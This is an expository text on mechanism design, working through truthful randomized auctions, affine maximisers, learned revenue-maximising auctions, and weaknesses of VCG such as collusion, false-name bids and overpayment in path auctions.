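The items on the designer's list can also be lotteries over outcomes. Suppose the authority lists two coin tosses, one between A and B and one between B and C. Their expected total costs are 16 and 17.5, so the authority picks the first. It applies the Groves formula to expected costs, so town 1 receives $H_1 - 9$, bears an average cost of 7 and has an expected utility of $H_1 - 16$. The earlier proof applies with expected costs in place of costs, so the mechanism is truthful in expectation.

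In *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, Dobzinski and Dughmi (2009) allocate identical units using a list of lotteries that comes close to every outcome but is still easy to search. Each allocation has its own lottery, which carries it out with probability between $1 - \varepsilon$ and 1 and otherwise gives nobody anything. The probability is higher for "rounder" allocations, in which every bidder's number of units is divisible by a large power of 2. If a bidder values 517 units barely more than 512, the better odds for 512 outweigh the extra units, so the search can skip 517. This leaves a manageable number of allocations. The chosen lottery is worth at least $1 - \varepsilon$ times the best allocation, because the best allocation's own lottery carries it out with at least that probability.

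Lavi and Swamy have a more general method, which starts by pretending that the seller can split the items.

1. Find the best split allocation, which is a tractable linear program, and calculate the VCG payments for it.
2. Divide the allocation and the payments by $\alpha$, a bound on how many times more valuable the best split allocation can be than the best whole one.
3. Write the reduced allocation as an average of whole allocations, and use the weights in the average as probabilities.

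Suppose three bidders each want a different pair of three items, and value their pairs at 10, 9 and 8. The seller knows the pairs but not the values. Any two pairs overlap, so without splitting items the seller can serve only one bidder, for a value of at most 10. If the seller can split items, each bidder can have half of its pair, for a total value of 13.5, and the VCG payments are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Here $\alpha$ is 1.5. Dividing the split allocation by $\alpha$ gives each bidder a third of its pair, so the seller picks one of the three bidders with equal probability and gives it its whole pair. The bidders pay 1, 2 and 1 respectively if they win, so their average payments are the VCG payments divided by 1.5. The expected total value is $27/3 = 9$.

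Dividing by $\alpha$ works because a seller can always hand out less. Lavi and Swamy have only partial results for problems where the designer must meet a requirement, as when a buyer needs every task done. Their third step also relies on the ellipsoid method, which is slow in practice. *Fast Convex Decomposition for Truthful Social Welfare Approximation* (Kraft, Fadaei and Bichler, 2014) replaces it with a faster procedure, but this worsens the guarantee by a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$.

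The table shows the factor by which the best total value can exceed the mechanism's, leaving out constant factors in the last two rows. Values are "submodular" if an extra item is worth less to a bidder the more items the bidder already has.

| Auction | Ignoring incentives | Fixed list of allocations | Randomised and truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical units | $1 + \varepsilon$ | 2 | $1 + \varepsilon$ |
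| Different items, any values | $\sqrt{m}$ | $m/\log m$ | $\sqrt{m}$ |
| Different items, submodular values | constant | between $\sqrt{m}/\log m$ and $\sqrt{m/\log m}$ | $(\log\log m)^2$ |

The method of Lavi and Swamy also achieves $1 + \varepsilon$ for different items if the number of copies of each is at least roughly proportional to $\log m$. Qiu proves that if honesty must be dominant for every random draw, a randomised mechanism needs exponential communication to come within 0.01% of the best total, even for two bidders whose values are a simple kind of gross substitutes.

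Some of the gain comes from requiring only that honesty be best on average. Dobzinski and Dughmi construct an auction in which two bidders must either share all the units, with at least one each, or get nothing. No fast universally truthful mechanism can guarantee a factor below 2 for this auction, but a fast mechanism that is truthful in expectation achieves $1 + \varepsilon$. In 2012, Berthold Vöcking removed this advantage for ordinary auctions of identical units by finding a universally truthful mechanism with the same guarantee.

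### Giving players a second chance

Nisan and Ronen also propose the *second-chance mechanism*, which keeps a good algorithm but gives a weaker guarantee than truthfulness. In a VCG-based mechanism, a player's only reason to lie is to help the algorithm find a better outcome, so the second-chance mechanism lets players offer that help openly.

Each player sends its costs and an *appeal*, a small program that takes everyone's reports and returns a modified version of them. The mechanism runs the algorithm on the original reports and on each modified version. It then picks the outcome that is best according to the original reports and pays by the Groves formula.

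Under the quick rule for the towns, town 1 can report its true cost of 10 for site A and send an appeal that changes the 10 to 1. The original reports lead to C, with a total of 18. The appeal leads to A, which has a total of 15 under the original reports, so the authority builds at A. If site A cost each of the other towns 6, the appeal would still lead to A, but the total there would be 22 and the authority would keep C. The town therefore gets any benefit the lie would bring without risking a loss. When everyone reports honestly, the total cost of the chosen site is never higher than that of the site the quick rule picks from the original reports.

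Honesty is still not a dominant strategy. The guarantee is weaker: an honest player can choose an appeal that leaves it knowing of no situation in which it would rather have acted differently. Nisan and Ronen compare this to a chess match between computer programs, where a player might submit the best program it knows without being able to calculate the best possible one. They prove the guarantee for players who have studied the algorithm but have not worked out how to exploit other players' appeals, provided that appeals get enough computing time. A player who could predict the others' appeals might still lie to make those appeals work better.

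Nisan later preferred to keep exact truthfulness, partly because it is unclear how to define a version of truthfulness that depends on what players can compute. What they can compute would vary with the algorithm, the input and the time available.

### Learning costs from comparisons

Sometimes the designer can find the exact minimum but has only estimates of the costs. A household may be unable to put a price on running its heating two hours later, but it can say which of two schedules it prefers. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) estimates each household's costs from $K$ such comparisons, then uses the estimates as reports in VCG with the pivot free term.

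The model treats answers as partly random. If one option is better for an honest household by 1 unit of money, the household chooses it 73% of the time, and more often when the difference is larger. Each household's cost is a weighted sum of known features of the allocation, such as the squared amount of energy it gives up, and only the weights are private. The planner chooses the comparisons that reveal most about the weights, then finds the weights that best fit the answers.

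Suppose the estimated difference in a household's cost between any two allocations is wrong by at most $\epsilon$. If the household answers honestly, the planner then chooses an allocation where $T$, the objective with the household's true cost, is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum. The household can therefore gain at most $\epsilon$ by answering dishonestly. Errors in other households' estimated costs don't increase this bound, because $T$ uses those estimates, just as it would use their reports.

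With high probability, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The same $\epsilon$ limits how much an honest household can lose by taking part. The errors add up across households, so total cost can exceed the true minimum by about $\epsilon$ per household.

Landolt and colleagues simulated a local electricity market in which a grid operator needs households to give up a fixed amount of energy. One household answered 1,000 comparisons as if its costs were higher or lower than they were. Its largest gain from doing so was 3 cents under VCG, compared with 22 cents when the operator paid each household its estimated cost. With few comparisons, lying could still be profitable under VCG.

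If the market runs repeatedly, the planner can alternate between asking households for comparisons and using the resulting estimates, with each period of use longer than the last. After $T$ rounds, the average gain from lying is at most of order $T^{-1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. The planner must also pay households enough in the comparison rounds to cover the highest cost they could bear. All these guarantees depend on a model of how people answer, including how random their choices are, and the planner must know this model in advance.

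## How should the weights and offsets be chosen?

Honesty is a best reply under any positive weights and any offsets, so a designer can choose them to suit its aims. If it wants the smallest total cost, it should give every player a weight of 1 and set each offset to the cost it would itself bear under that outcome, such as 30 for importing. Other numbers can lead it to pick an outcome with a higher total cost. It may still prefer them if it cares more about some players or wants to pay the players less.

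### Protecting a town or penalising a site

A larger weight protects a player from outcomes that cost it a lot. If town 1 has weight $w$ and the others have weight 1, the objectives are $10w + 5$ at site A, $4w + 13$ at B, $6w + 12$ at C and 30 for importing. The choice depends on $w$:

| Town 1's weight | Outcome | Cost to town 1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.33 | Site A | 10 | 15 |
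| 1.33 to 4.25 | Site B | 4 | 17 |
| above 4.25 | Import | 0 | 30 |

Protection becomes more expensive as it increases. Moving the plant from A to B saves town 1 a cost of 6 and adds 2 to the total. Importing saves the town another 4 and adds 13.

A positive offset makes an outcome less likely to be chosen, and a negative one makes it more likely, whoever bears the outcome's cost. An infinite positive offset rules the outcome out. Suppose site A lies beside a nature reserve whose loss none of the towns would include in its reported cost. The authority can add 3 to A's objective, which raises it to 18 and moves the plant to B. The 3 stays the same whatever the towns report, while the effect of a weight grows with the town's reported cost.

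The authority cannot give a town a different weight at each site while keeping truthful reporting optimal. Suppose it doubles town 1's cost at A but not at B, and site C is too expensive to matter. If B costs the town 4, the plant moves from A to B once A costs the town more than 6. If B costs it 12, the plant moves once A costs it more than 10. The town must be indifferent at the switching point, so the payment at A must be 2 higher than at B in the first case and 2 lower in the second. No price list that is fixed independently of the town's report can do both. *Methods for Boosting Revenue in Combinatorial Auctions* (Likhodedov and Sandholm, 2004) proves the corresponding result for bidders and bundles of items.

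### A reserve price for the plant

When every town can refuse to take part, an authority that always builds at the cheapest site must pay at least 60. It can pay less if it sometimes imports when building would be cheaper.

Suppose the authority uses $g$ instead of 30, the real cost of importing, in both the objective and the payments, and sets every free term to $g$. If it imports, each town receives $g - g = 0$. If it builds at a site with total cost $M$, the payments add up to $3g - 2M$, which is $3g - 30$ for site A. Each town then gains $g - M$, which is never negative because the authority builds only when $M$ is at most $g$.

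| $g$ | Town 1 receives | Town 2 receives | Town 3 receives | Total paid | Each town's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 | 17 | 18 | 60 | 15 |
| 20 | 15 | 7 | 8 | 30 | 5 |
| 16 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 18 | 1 |

$g$ works as a reserve price, the largest total cost at which the authority will build. If the cheapest site cost the towns 18 and $g$ were 16, the authority would import for 30, which is 12 more than the cost of building.

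How low to set $g$ depends on what the authority expects the smallest total to be. If it thinks the smallest total is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 30, its average spending, including on imports, is $g^2/15 + 30 - g$, and the region's average total cost is $g^2/60 + 30 - g$.

| $g$ | Average spending | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 15 |
| 20 | 36.7 | 16.7 |
| 16 | 31.1 | 18.3 |
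| 7.5 | 26.3 | 23.4 |

At $g = 30$ the authority spends twice as much on average as it would by importing every time. Its spending is lowest at $g = 7.5$, but it imports in three cases out of four, and the average total cost is more than 50% above the minimum of 15. An authority that gives its own money the same weight as the towns' harm should keep $g$ at 30, because a payment only moves money between them. An authority that must raise the money through damaging taxes has a reason to set $g$ lower.

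Towns still report truthfully when an offset is not a real cost, because the proof requires only that the same number appear in the objective and in the payments, and that it be fixed before anyone reports. The authority can even announce $g$ openly. But if it read the reports first and then set $g$ at 1 more than the smallest reported total, each town would receive its reported cost plus 1, and every town would overstate its costs, as in the reimbursement scheme. The authority must also keep to $g$ afterwards. If the reports came to 18 and $g$ were 16, it would be tempted to reverse its decision and build, and towns that expected this would no longer face the payments in the table.

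### Raising an auctioneer's revenue

An auctioneer who wants revenue has the same problem with the signs reversed. VCG earns nothing from a single bidder, because that bidder's presence makes nobody else worse off. If the bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, a reserve price of 0.5 earns 0.25 on average. *Mixed-bundling auctions with reserve prices* (Tang and Sandholm, 2012) describes a reserve price as VCG with the seller added as a bidder who pretends to value the items. The authority does the same when it pretends that importing costs $g$.

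Roger Myerson worked out the revenue-maximising auction for a single item in 1981. Let $F(v)$ be the probability that a bidder's value is below $v$, and $f(v)$ the density at $v$. The seller computes the bidder's *virtual value*,

$$v - \frac{1 - F(v)}{f(v)},$$

and sells to the bidder with the highest one, provided it is positive, at the lowest bid that would still have won. If the bidder's value is uniform between 0 and $h$, the formula gives $2v - h$. Ranking bidders by $2v - h$ is the same as ranking them by $v - h/2$, so with uniform values this auction is an affine maximiser with equal weights and a boost (a reversed offset) of $-h/2$ for selling to that bidder.

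Suppose one bidder's value lies between 0 and 1 and another's between 0 and 4, so the boosts are −0.5 and −2. If they bid 0.9 and 3.5, their scores are 0.4 and 1.5. The second bidder wins and pays $2 + 0.4 = 2.4$, compared with 0.9 in Vickrey's auction. If they bid 0.9 and 2.2, the scores are 0.4 and 0.2, so the first bidder wins and pays 0.7, although it values the item less. The seller accepts such worse results because the handicap makes the stronger bidder pay more when its value is high.

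With several items, the seller can also earn more by selling them together. Suppose one bidder values a table at 8 and a lamp at 2, another values them at 3 and 6, and each values the pair at the sum. VCG sells the table to the first bidder for 3 and the lamp to the second for 2, earning 5. A second-price auction for the pair earns 9, because the bidders value it at 10 and 9. With two bidders whose values add in this way, selling the bundle never earns less than separate second-price sales, but an item may go to the bidder who values it less.

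*Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items* finds the best compromise between bundling and separate sales in one case. Each bidder's value for each item is uniform between $c$ and $c + 1$. If $c$ is at least 91/15 (about 6.07), one affine maximiser earns at least as much as any truthful auction in which honest bidders never lose by taking part, including auctions that use lotteries. This maximiser has equal weights, a penalty of 1/3 for splitting the items between the bidders, and a reserve price slightly above $2c$ for the pair. The theorem has been checked with the proof assistant Lean.

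For example, take $c = 10$, and suppose the first bidder values the two items at 10.9 and 10.2, and the second values them at 10.4 and 10.5. VCG gives each bidder one item and earns $10.4 + 10.2 = 20.6$. With the penalty, splitting the items scores $21.4 - 0.33 = 21.07$, just below the 21.1 for giving both to the first bidder, who then pays 20.9. Averaged over the bidders' possible values, revenue is 20.79, compared with 20.67 for VCG. Nearly all of this gain comes from the penalty, since the reserve adds only about 0.00001.

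### Searching for good parameters

There is no known general formula for the best auction of several items, so researchers search for good weights and boosts. The search has to start from some belief about the bidders, because Likhodedov and Sandholm show that no deterministic truthful auction that ignores what the seller knows can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best revenue, if honest bidders must never end up worse off by taking part. If the belief is wrong, the seller earns less, but honesty is still a dominant strategy.

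Likhodedov and Sandholm drew bidders' values at random from an assumed distribution, computed the average revenue, and adjusted the weights and offsets step by step as long as revenue rose. For two bidders and two items with values uniform between 0 and 1, this raised revenue from 0.67 under VCG to 0.88 ± 0.02. The gain was larger when the bidders' value distributions differed. In one example, one bidder valued each item between 1 and 2, the other valued each between 1 and 5, and the pair was worth up to 1 more or less than the sum of the two items' values. Revenue rose from 2.85 to 4.21.

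The search quickly becomes difficult because every allocation can have its own boost, and three bidders and ten items already have $4^{10}$ allocations, or about a million. Likhodedov and Sandholm prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always tell which of two values for a single boost yields more revenue, even when it knows the bidders' values. Their later paper, *Automated Design of Revenue-Maximizing Combinatorial Auctions* (2015), presents methods that use economic reasoning to narrow the search and need only samples of bidders' values.

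Searching a smaller family of auctions can find a better one than searching a larger family. Tang and Sandholm considered only affine maximisers with three parameters, a reserve for each item and a bonus for selling both to one bidder, and solved for the best values exactly. In the same auction with values between 0 and 1, this gave revenue of 0.871, while an earlier search over all affine maximisers had reached only 0.860. It is still unknown whether any truthful auction can beat 0.871 there, because the optimality result above requires higher values of $c$ unless the seller must sell both items.

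### Learning the list of allocations

Recent methods learn which allocations to offer as well as how much to favour them. Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson (2022), in *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions*, start with a few thousand random lotteries over allocations, each with its own boost. They then use gradient descent to adjust both the lotteries and the boosts to raise revenue on simulated bidders. The best-scoring lottery can change abruptly, which gradient descent handles badly, so during training they replace it with a smooth average weighted towards the highest-scoring lotteries. The finished auction always chooses the lottery with the highest score from a fixed list, so it is exactly truthful.

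In *A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design*, Duan, Sun and colleagues (2023) train a network that produces the weights, boosts and list from public descriptions of the bidders and items. The network does not take the bids as input, because a bidder who could influence the parameters would have a reason to lie. The table shows average revenue when every value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values. "Separate" means running Myerson's auction for each item.

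| Bidders, items | VCG | Separate | Curry and colleagues | Duan and colleagues | Best approximately truthful network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 1.66 | 2.08 | 2.24 | 2.28 | 2.38 |
| 3, 10 | 5.00 | 5.31 | 5.35 | 5.59 | 5.92 |
| 5, 5 | 3.33 | 3.36 | 2.85 | 3.39 | 3.48 |

The method of Duan and colleagues earns 37% more than VCG with two bidders and five items, but only 2% more with five bidders, who already push up one another's prices. The lottery method earned less than VCG with five bidders. VCG is itself an affine maximiser, so the shortfall comes from the training and the shorter list of allocations. The last column comes from networks that can represent almost any auction, but bidders can still gain slightly by lying in them. Curry and colleagues think that in most settings some exactly truthful auction outside the affine family probably also earns more than the best one inside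 it. Roberts's theorem doesn't exclude such auctions, because bidders cannot have arbitrary values for every outcome.

The trained auctions are easy to interpret. With two bidders and two items, Curry and colleagues' auction started with 4,096 lotteries but used only 7 to 10 after training, all of them deterministic. Lotteries can matter a great deal in other settings. In one designed to favour them, with two bidders who each wanted at most one of four items, auctions with lotteries earned 2.06 on average over eight training runs, against 0.84 for auctions with learned boosts on deterministic allocations. The worst run with lotteries earned 1.87, and the best run without them earned 1.46. In Duan and colleagues' auctions for two bidders and five items, one of the allocations that often won gave nobody anything and had a large boost, which acted as a reserve price even though the training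 did not specify one.

Duan and colleagues also measured how much the weights and boosts each contribute to revenue. In an auction with five bidders and two items, the full method earned 0.755. It earned 0.701 with all weights fixed at 1, and only 0.336 with all boosts fixed at zero. In auctions where bidders are alike, using equal weights hardly reduces revenue.

Neither method suits bidders for whom a bundle is worth more or less than the sum of its items. *Automated Deterministic Auction Design with Objective Decomposition* (2024) handles such bidders with ordinary allocations instead of lotteries. It estimates how revenue responds to the parameters by making small random changes to them and solving the allocation problem again. The number of extra problems doesn't grow with the number of bidders.

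### Charging for what other bids reveal

All these auctions combine the weights and boosts with the pivot rule's free term, and this limits them when bidders' values are related. Suppose two bidders' values for an item always add up to 1. If one bids 0.3, the seller knows that the other's value is 0.7 and would like to charge that. The ideal price is therefore 1 minus the rival's bid, so it falls as the rival's bid rises. But in an affine maximiser with ordinary allocations and the pivot rule, a winner's price can never fall as a rival's bid rises.

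*Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* adds a charge to each bidder's payment that depends only on the other bids, which amounts to changing the free term. In the example, the extra charge can be 1 minus twice the rival's bid, or zero if that is negative. When the rival bids 0.3, the winner pays Vickrey's price of 0.3 plus a charge of 0.4, which equals its value of 0.7. Truthful bidding remains a dominant strategy because no bidder can influence its own extra charge.

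The bidder may lose money by taking part, because it owes the charge whether or not it wins. If the first bidder's value were 0.6, it would win, pay 0.7 and lose 0.1. If it bid too low to win, it would pay 0.4 and get nothing. It would rather not have taken part, but it still has no reason to lie. The largest charge that avoids such losses is the smallest gain the bidder could make without the charge, given the other bids and the values it might hold. The weakest-type mechanism uses the same limit.

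The paper trains one network for the weights, boosts and list, and another for the extra charge, with a penalty whenever an honest bidder loses money. To rule out losses, it lets any bidder who would lose money withdraw after the result, receiving nothing and paying nothing. The bidder's utility is then the larger of its old utility and zero. Any bid that maximised the old utility also maximises the new one, so honesty stays optimal.

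In the main simulations, each item has a random total value between 0.5 and 1, split at random among the bidders, so when one bidder's value is high, the others' tend to be low.

| Bidders, items, link between values | VCG | Learned affine maximiser | With extra charge | With extra charge and withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, strong | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 3, 10, strong | 1.76 | 3.14 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
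| 5, 5, weaker | 0.94 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.03 |

Without the option to withdraw, honest bidders lost money in 0.5% to 4% of cases. The gain from the charge shrinks as the link weakens. For a single item and independent values, the paper proves that the charge adds nothing to the best affine maximiser without lotteries.

The gap can also be very large. Suppose one bidder's value lies between 0.01 and 1, distributed so that any fixed price earns at most 0.01 on average, and a rival's tiny value falls linearly as the first bidder's rises. An affine maximiser without lotteries earns at most about 0.01 from the first bidder. But the first bidder's value can be calculated exactly from the rival's bid, so the extra charge can collect all of it, 0.047 on average. The paper shows that lowering the lowest possible value can make the affine maximiser's share of the possible revenue arbitrarily small.

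Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that a seller who knows how values are related can often collect the bidders' entire gain, if bidders need only break even on average. The seller can learn the newer charge from samples, but it must meet a stricter participation standard. With this charge, two bidders with the same value may pay different prices because their rivals bid differently, which the paper calls price discrimination. *Socially efficient mechanism on the minimum budget* (2024) likewise suggests finding the best weights and boosts first, then improving the free term separately.

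### Selling space in a generated image

*DiffAuction* (Su, Si and Wang, 2026) applies a learned affine maximiser to advertising in AI-generated pictures. Several advertisers' products appear in the same picture, and the platform decides how prominent each should be. It offers 19 mixes of prominence and the option of showing no advertisement, whose boost is zero. For each mix, the platform estimates from earlier images how strongly each product invites clicks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Advertisers report what a unit on this scale is worth to them in each mix, and the platform picks one mix for everybody. It learns the weights and boosts and fixes them before the bidding.

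Su and colleagues compared the result with VCG and with a simple reserve-price rule, which uses equal weights and handicaps each mix by half the total of its click estimates. "Smooth" values change gradually from one mix to the next, while "independent" values are unrelated across mixes.

| Advertisers, values | VCG | Simple reserve | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, smooth | 0.159 | 0.404 | 0.424 |
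| 2, independent | 0.370 | 0.565 | 0.854 |
| 3, smooth | 0.202 | 0.524 | 0.546 |
| 3, independent | 0.350 | 0.603 | 0.909 |

When values are smooth, most of the gain comes from having a reserve at all, and learning adds about 5%. Learning adds about 50% when values are independent. Su and colleagues generated the values at random, without real advertisers, and assumed that the platform knows the distribution. A platform that knows less about its advertisers should expect a smaller gain.

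## What does the truthfulness guarantee leave out?

In a truthful mechanism, a player who acts alone and under its own name cannot gain by misstating its costs. Two players who coordinate their reports may still gain, and so may one player who pretends to be two. Truthfulness also doesn't limit what the designer pays or stop the designer from cheating. It is of little use if the players don't realise that honesty is in their interest.

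### Towns that act together

When all three towns are honest under the pivot rule, the plant goes to A, town 2 pays 5 and town 3 pays 1. Suppose these two towns agree beforehand that each will report 20 for B and 20 for C, and its true cost for A. The authority then computes these totals:

| Outcome | All towns | Without town 2 | Without town 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | **15** | **13** | **12** |
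| Site B | 44 | 24 | 24 |
| Site C | 46 | 26 | 26 |
| Import | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Site A now wins even if the authority leaves out one of the two towns, so neither town changes the decision and neither pays anything. Town 2 is 5 better off and town 3 is 1 better off.

Each town, by lying, removes the other's payment and leaves its own unchanged. A town that breaks the deal and reports honestly therefore gains nothing, so the deal is easy to keep.

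The same lies can also put the plant in the wrong place. Suppose site A's cost to town 1 were 20 instead of 10. With honest reports, the plant would go to B, at a total cost of 17. With the two towns' lies, it goes to A, at a total cost of 25. Town 2 then bears a cost of 2 instead of 9, and town 3 bears a cost of 3 instead of a cost of 4 plus a payment of 2.

A different free term would not solve the problem. If town 3 raises its report for A by 1, then, leaving aside the free term, town 2 pays 1 more if the plant goes to A and the same as before if it goes to B. The free term can depend on town 3's report, but it must change by the same amount at both sites, so town 2's payment changes for at least one site. There will always be cases where one town can raise another's income at no cost to itself.

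*Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* (Rothkopf, 2007) makes the same point about auctions. Two bidders value an item at $100 and $90, so in Vickrey's auction it should sell for $90. The stronger bidder bribes the weaker to bid no more than $10, and bids $100 itself. If the weaker bidder breaks the agreement and bids $90, it still loses, and it forfeits the bribe. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the stronger bidder would have to bid $10 to profit from the deal, and the weaker could then take the item for $11. According to *Bidder collusion* (2006), collusion is probably the most serious practical threat to an auction's revenue, yet people who propose new auctions seem to give it little attention.

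### One owner under several names

A single player can get the benefits of collusion by inventing its partners. Suppose a buyer needs a path through a network, the cheapest path costs 10, and the only other path costs 20. What the buyer pays under VCG depends on how many people own the cheap path:

| Owners of the cheap path | Each receives | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| One, with a cost of 10 | 20 | 20 |
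| Two, with a cost of 5 each | 20 − 5 = 15 | 30 |
| Ten, with a cost of 1 each | 20 − 9 = 11 | 110 |

With $k$ owners the total payment is $10 + 10k$, so a single owner who registers the path as two links under two names receives 30 instead of 20. If both names report a cost of 0, each receives 20, for a total of 40. Ten names that all report 0 would receive 200 in total.

Splitting pays here because the buyer needs every link of the path. Losing any one of them would force the buyer onto the path that costs 20, so each owner collects the full saving of 10. When suppliers can replace one another, merging pays instead, as Vickrey noticed. To compare the two cases, write $M$ for the smallest total cost with everyone present, $M_{-1}$ for the smallest total without player 1, and $M_{-12}$ for the smallest total without players 1 and 2. With equal weights and Clarke's kind of free term, the profits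 of two suppliers are

$$(M_{-1} - M) + (M_{-2} - M) \text{ if they are separate, and } M_{-12} - M \text{ if they merge.}$$

When everyone reports truthfully, two owners of the cheap path earn a combined profit of $10 + 10 = 20$, but the minimum cost would rise by only $20 - 10 = 10$ if both withdrew. In Vickrey's market, where the agency needs two units and the four suppliers' costs are 2, 3, 5 and 9, the two cheapest suppliers earn a combined profit of $3 + 2 = 5$, and the minimum cost would rise by $14 - 5 = 9$ if both withdrew.

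*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) turned this comparison into a general condition. It calls an auction *false-name-proof* if each bidder does best by bidding honestly under one name. VCG has this property if a newcomer never adds more to the total value when more bidders are already present, whatever values the bidders might hold or declare. This condition holds, for example, if the units for sale are identical and each further unit is worth no more to a bidder than the last.

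Without such a condition, no auction that always chooses the best allocation is false-name-proof. The proof assumes that honest bidders never lose money and compares three situations. In each, two items are for sale and one bidder wants only the pair, which it values at 11.

1. Two other bidders want one item each and value it at 10. They win, since 20 is more than 11. Each would still have won with any value above 1, so neither can pay more than about 1. If one did, a bidder whose value really was just above 1 would either lose money or have a reason to lie.
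2. A single rival values each item at 10 and the pair at 20. It could pose as the two bidders above and get both items for about 2, so the auction can't charge it more than that when it uses one name.
3. A single rival values each item at 5 and the pair at 10. The pair should go to the bidder who values it at 11. But the rival can claim to value each item at 10, win both and pay about 2, for a gain of 8.

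For paths, the corresponding result applies when one person can own several links. *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* therefore starts with owners who each have one link but may pretend it is several. Its first mechanism doubles a path's reported cost for each link after the first, picks the path with the lowest result, and pays each owner the highest amount it could have reported and still won. If there are two single-link paths with reported costs of 10 and 20, the winner receives 20. If the winner splits its link in two, the two names can report at most 10 between them and still win, so each receives at most 10 and the owner at most 20. With three names, the limit drops to 5 and the total to 15.

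The penalty also applies to paths whose links have different owners. If ten links cost 1 each and a direct link costs 1,000, the ten-link path counts as $10 \times 2^9 = 5{,}120$. The buyer takes the direct link and pays 5,120 for it. In the worst case, payments are about $2^n$ times a natural benchmark, where $n$ is the number of links in the network, and every false-name-proof mechanism has cases about as bad. The paper's other mechanism also works for people who own several links. It adds a penalty to each path's cost instead of multiplying it, and the buyer never pays more than a reserve cost fixed in advance. But if no path's cost plus penalty is within the reserve, the buyer gets no path.

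### How much must a truthful buyer overpay?

A buyer may overpay even when everyone uses their real name. In the table above, ten honest owners receive a total of 110 for a path that costs 10, although another path is available for 20. Even if the second path cost only 11, a hundred owners on the first path would receive a total of $10 + 100 \times 1 = 110$. *Frugal path mechanisms* (2002) drew attention to such cases and examined whether another truthful mechanism could avoid them.

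Elkind, Sahai and Steiglitz, in *Frugality in Path Auctions*, proved that none can, provided owners never lose by taking part. Let $c(P)$ be the cost of the cheapest path, $c(Q)$ the cost of the only alternative, and $k$ the number of links on the shorter of the two. Every truthful mechanism can then face costs that force it to pay at least

$$c(P) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,k\,\big(c(Q) - c(P)\big).$$

The argument is easy to follow with two separate paths of ten links each, where every link costs 1.

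1. Raise the cost of one link on each path to 11. There are 100 ways to choose this pair of links, and in each case the mechanism buys one path and rejects the other.
2. In each case, put a mark on the raised link of the rejected path. The 100 marks fall on 20 links, so some link has at least five. Say that this link is on path $Q$. When it costs 11, the mechanism prefers path $P$ even if any one of five particular links on $P$ also costs 11.
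3. Keep that link on $Q$ at 11 and return every link on $P$ to 1. A winning link can't lose by becoming cheaper, so the mechanism still buys $P$. Path $P$ now costs 10, and $Q$ costs 20.
4. Each of the five links on $P$ could have reported 11 and still won, so its owner must receive at least 11. The other five owners receive at least 1 each, which makes 60 in total.

VCG pays 110 in the same situation, so it is within a factor of two of the best that any truthful mechanism can guarantee here. The bound also holds on average for mechanisms that pick a truthful rule at random.

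A buyer with some idea of the likely costs can pay much less on average. Elkind and colleagues adapt Myerson's auction so that the buyer picks the path with the smallest total *virtual cost*. If a link's cost is below $x$ with probability $F(x)$, and $f$ is the density, its virtual cost is $x + F(x)/f(x)$. For two separate paths of $n$ links with exponentially distributed costs, the average payment to each winning owner grows like $\sqrt{n}$ under VCG but only like $\log n$ under this mechanism. If costs are uniform between 0 and some maximum, the virtual cost is twice the cost. The best mechanism then buys the same path as VCG but never pays an owner more than the maximum. If the buyer in our example knew that costs were uniform between 0 and 3, it would pay the ten owners 30 instead of 110.

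In *Beyond VCG*, Karlin, Kempe and Tamir ask how much of the expense comes from requiring truthfulness. Their benchmark is roughly what the buyer would pay in the cheapest equilibrium of an auction in which the winners receive their own bids. In our example, the ten owners would raise their bids until the bids totalled 20, so VCG pays 5.5 times the benchmark.

VCG never pays more than the benchmark if and only if the acceptable teams form a *matroid*, a structure in which members are interchangeable one for one. This condition holds for a buyer who wants to connect every node of a network, because the buyer can replace any one lost link with a single other link.

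For paths they propose a mechanism that comes within a constant factor of the best possible ratio on any given network, while VCG can be worse by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. When there are only two separate paths, the mechanism multiplies each path's cost by the square root of its number of links, which gives the owners unequal weights. If the rival path in our example is a single link, the ten-link path has a weighted cost of $\sqrt{10} \times 10 = 31.6$ and the single link has 20. The buyer takes the single link and pays 31.6 instead of the 110 it would pay under VCG, though the true cost of the chosen path rises from 10 to 20.

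All of these bounds are for unfavourable costs or networks. Joan Feigenbaum and colleagues calculated that VCG would overpay by an average of 44% on the graph of routes between Internet domains if every link cost the same.

### Selling two licences for nothing

A seller can have the opposite problem. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* describes a government selling two radio licences. Bidder 1 wants only the pair and would pay $2 billion for it. Bidders 2 and 3 want one licence each and would each pay $2 billion. VCG gives the licences to bidders 2 and 3 and charges them nothing. Without bidder 2, the other bidders could get at most $2 billion of value in total, which bidder 3 gets anyway, so bidder 2's presence doesn't reduce their total. The same is true of bidder 3.

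The government would have earned more if bidder 3 had bid less. If bidder 3 values a licence at $v$ billion, with $v$ between 0 and 2, bidder 3 pays nothing and bidder 2 pays $2 - v$ billion. Each extra dollar that bidder 3 bids therefore reduces the government's revenue by a dollar, and if bidder 3 doesn't bid at all, the government earns $2 billion.

Bidders in the example can also win by fraud. Suppose bidders 2 and 3 value a licence at only $0.5 billion each, so that bidder 1 would win if everyone bid honestly. If bidders 2 and 3 both bid $2 billion instead, they win both licences and pay nothing. A single company that values the pair at $1 billion can do the same by bidding under two names.

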